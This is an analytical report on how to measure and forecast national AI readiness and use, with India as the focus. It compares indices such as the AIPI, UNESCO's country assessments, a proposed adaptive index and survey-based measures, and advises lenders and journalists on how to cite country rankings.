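The best starting point for a forecast of AI use is the latest measured use. Suppose a forecaster in mid-2025 had assumed that use would grow 8 percent in every country over the next half-year, which turned out to be the world's rate. The forecast for India would have been 15.3 percent (14.2 × 1.08), 0.4 points below Microsoft's later estimate. The error would have been 0.6 points for Viet Nam and 2.7 points for South Korea. Over such a short period, a readiness score could have improved these forecasts only slightly, except in unusual cases like South Korea. The AIPI has only one set of scores, so it can't account for a sudden change.

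Income and occupations matter more when forecasting AI use several years ahead, or when estimating it where nobody has measured it. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* puts 15 percent of South Asian workers in jobs that AI strongly complements, and most of the region's other jobs are low-skilled, agricultural or manual. AI use at work may therefore level off sooner in India than in countries with more office jobs, although use by students and people at home can keep raising the total.

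The AIPI belongs in the forecast only if it improves predictions for countries left out when fitting the model. India's score and AI use are both high for its income, which suggests the index could help. But India is one of seven poorer countries that Mandon identified as scoring above what the complexity of their economies predicts, and AI use in the other six is mixed. Like India, Viet Nam (23.5 percent) and Tunisia (12.7) are above the 10.9 percent average for lower-middle-income countries. Morocco matches the average, while Ghana (9.3), Sri Lanka (6.6) and Rwanda (6.3) are below it. This is weak evidence in either direction, because Rwanda is poorer than the others and Ghana's figure appears to be a regional estimate.

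### For a lender or journalist

A reader who has to summarise India's position in a sentence should use a band. On the AIPI, India is in the middle third of countries, and it would have to rise 14 places or fall 45 to leave it. A small correction, such as the one that moved Ukraine from 40th to 41st on the Oxford index, won't change a country's band unless the country is close to the edge, so it helps to mention when it is.

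Comparing India with income groups is more informative still. A journalist could write that India scored above the average for lower-middle-income countries on the IMF's 2023 index and about level with the average for upper-middle-income countries. That sentence gives the publisher and the date, and it would remain true under most reasonable changes to the formula.

The World Bank's phrase "top 10 leading emerging-market performers" also places India in a band, which is better than giving an exact rank. But Business Standard's report doesn't name the index behind the phrase or the other nine countries, so readers can't check the claim.

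A lender also needs to know whether AI readiness affects the chance of repayment after accounting for the country's debt, growth and reserves. None of the four main indices comes with evidence that it does. For a loan to an outsourcing company, the threat to call-centre work is probably more relevant than any national score. Business Standard reports that multinational companies' service centres in India employed 2.36 million professionals in 2025, up from 1.9 million a year earlier, so more jobs are at stake.

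### Country assessments and the adaptive index

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, assesses countries without ranking them. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology covers a country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technology and infrastructure, according to Outlook Business. Each assessment produces a report with a diagnosis and recommendations. UNESCO and India's IT ministry launched India's report in February 2026 (UNESCO, 2026).

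This method can reveal things that statistics miss, such as the gap between large and small cities. It is also slow and labour-intensive. India's report drew on more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch, and appeared eight months after the last of five consultations. PIB (2025), the Indian government's press office, lists sessions in New Delhi, Bangalore, Hyderabad and Guwahati, all large cities. The government's IndiaAI Mission was a partner in the work, which gave the researchers access to officials but also involved the government in assessing itself.

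This depth makes countries harder to compare. A reader can't use India's report to tell whether India is ahead of Viet Nam, even if Viet Nam has a report too, because each report is based on different evidence from different people. *Are We Ready for AI?* describes this trade-off as inherent: the more an assessment captures local conditions, the harder it is to keep consistent across countries.

Its author, Levy Yeyati, proposes a compromise called the Adaptive AI Readiness Index. Every country would report on common foundations such as electricity, digital skills and competent institutions, and on its capacity to learn and adjust. It would then choose tracks that match its goals:

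- **Innovation** covers research, patents and start-ups.
- **Economic transformation** covers adoption by firms and gains in productivity.
- **Social resilience** covers workers' ability to adapt, inclusion and rights.
- **Development** covers rural services, the informal economy and technology that skips older stages.

Governments, businesses and civil society groups would set the weights together, and each country would measure how far it is from its own goals. India might choose the development track, which could count research on local languages and the share of public services that use AI. It might add social resilience because of its call-centre workers.

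The plan would start with a 12-month pilot in Latin America, expand to 30 to 50 countries in years two and three, and create permanent institutions after that. Regional bodies would give technical help but wouldn't score countries, and lenders wouldn't tie money to the results. Levy Yeyati expects this to remove the temptation to "invest for the index", since Uruguay could close its gaps without overtaking Estonia.

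The adaptive index would remove one temptation but add another, because a government that sets its own goals can close a gap by lowering the goal, and one that chooses its own tracks can avoid its weakest subject. Public consultation would make this harder where civil society groups are strong. Many of the suggested indicators, such as the share of manufacturing output that comes from AI-enabled processes, would also need new surveys, which the poorest countries can least afford. Levy Yeyati accepts that scores on the adaptive index alone would not be comparable across countries and wants a conventional composite index to run beside it, so governments would have to pay for both.

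### Measuring use directly

The remaining alternative is to ask people whether they use AI. The Center for Data Innovation describes a 2026 index based on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including India. Their answers can show whether officials have AI tools at work, which points for a published strategy cannot.

But the survey covered only ten countries, and the samples are small. If each country supplied a tenth of the respondents, or about 334 people, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of 5.4 points. Two countries would have to differ by about 7.6 points for a reader to be reasonably confident that the gap wasn't chance, and that assumes the officials who answered were typical of the rest. Surveying 1,000 officials in each of 174 countries would cut the margin to 3.1 points, but it would take 174,000 interviews.

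Microsoft's estimates need no interviews, so they are cheaper and more current, but they are less certain for a country like India, where many people go online only by phone. Neither method shows why people don't use AI. An official in a small Indian town may never have tried it because of a poor connection, a lack of training or a rule against it, and each would need a different remedy.
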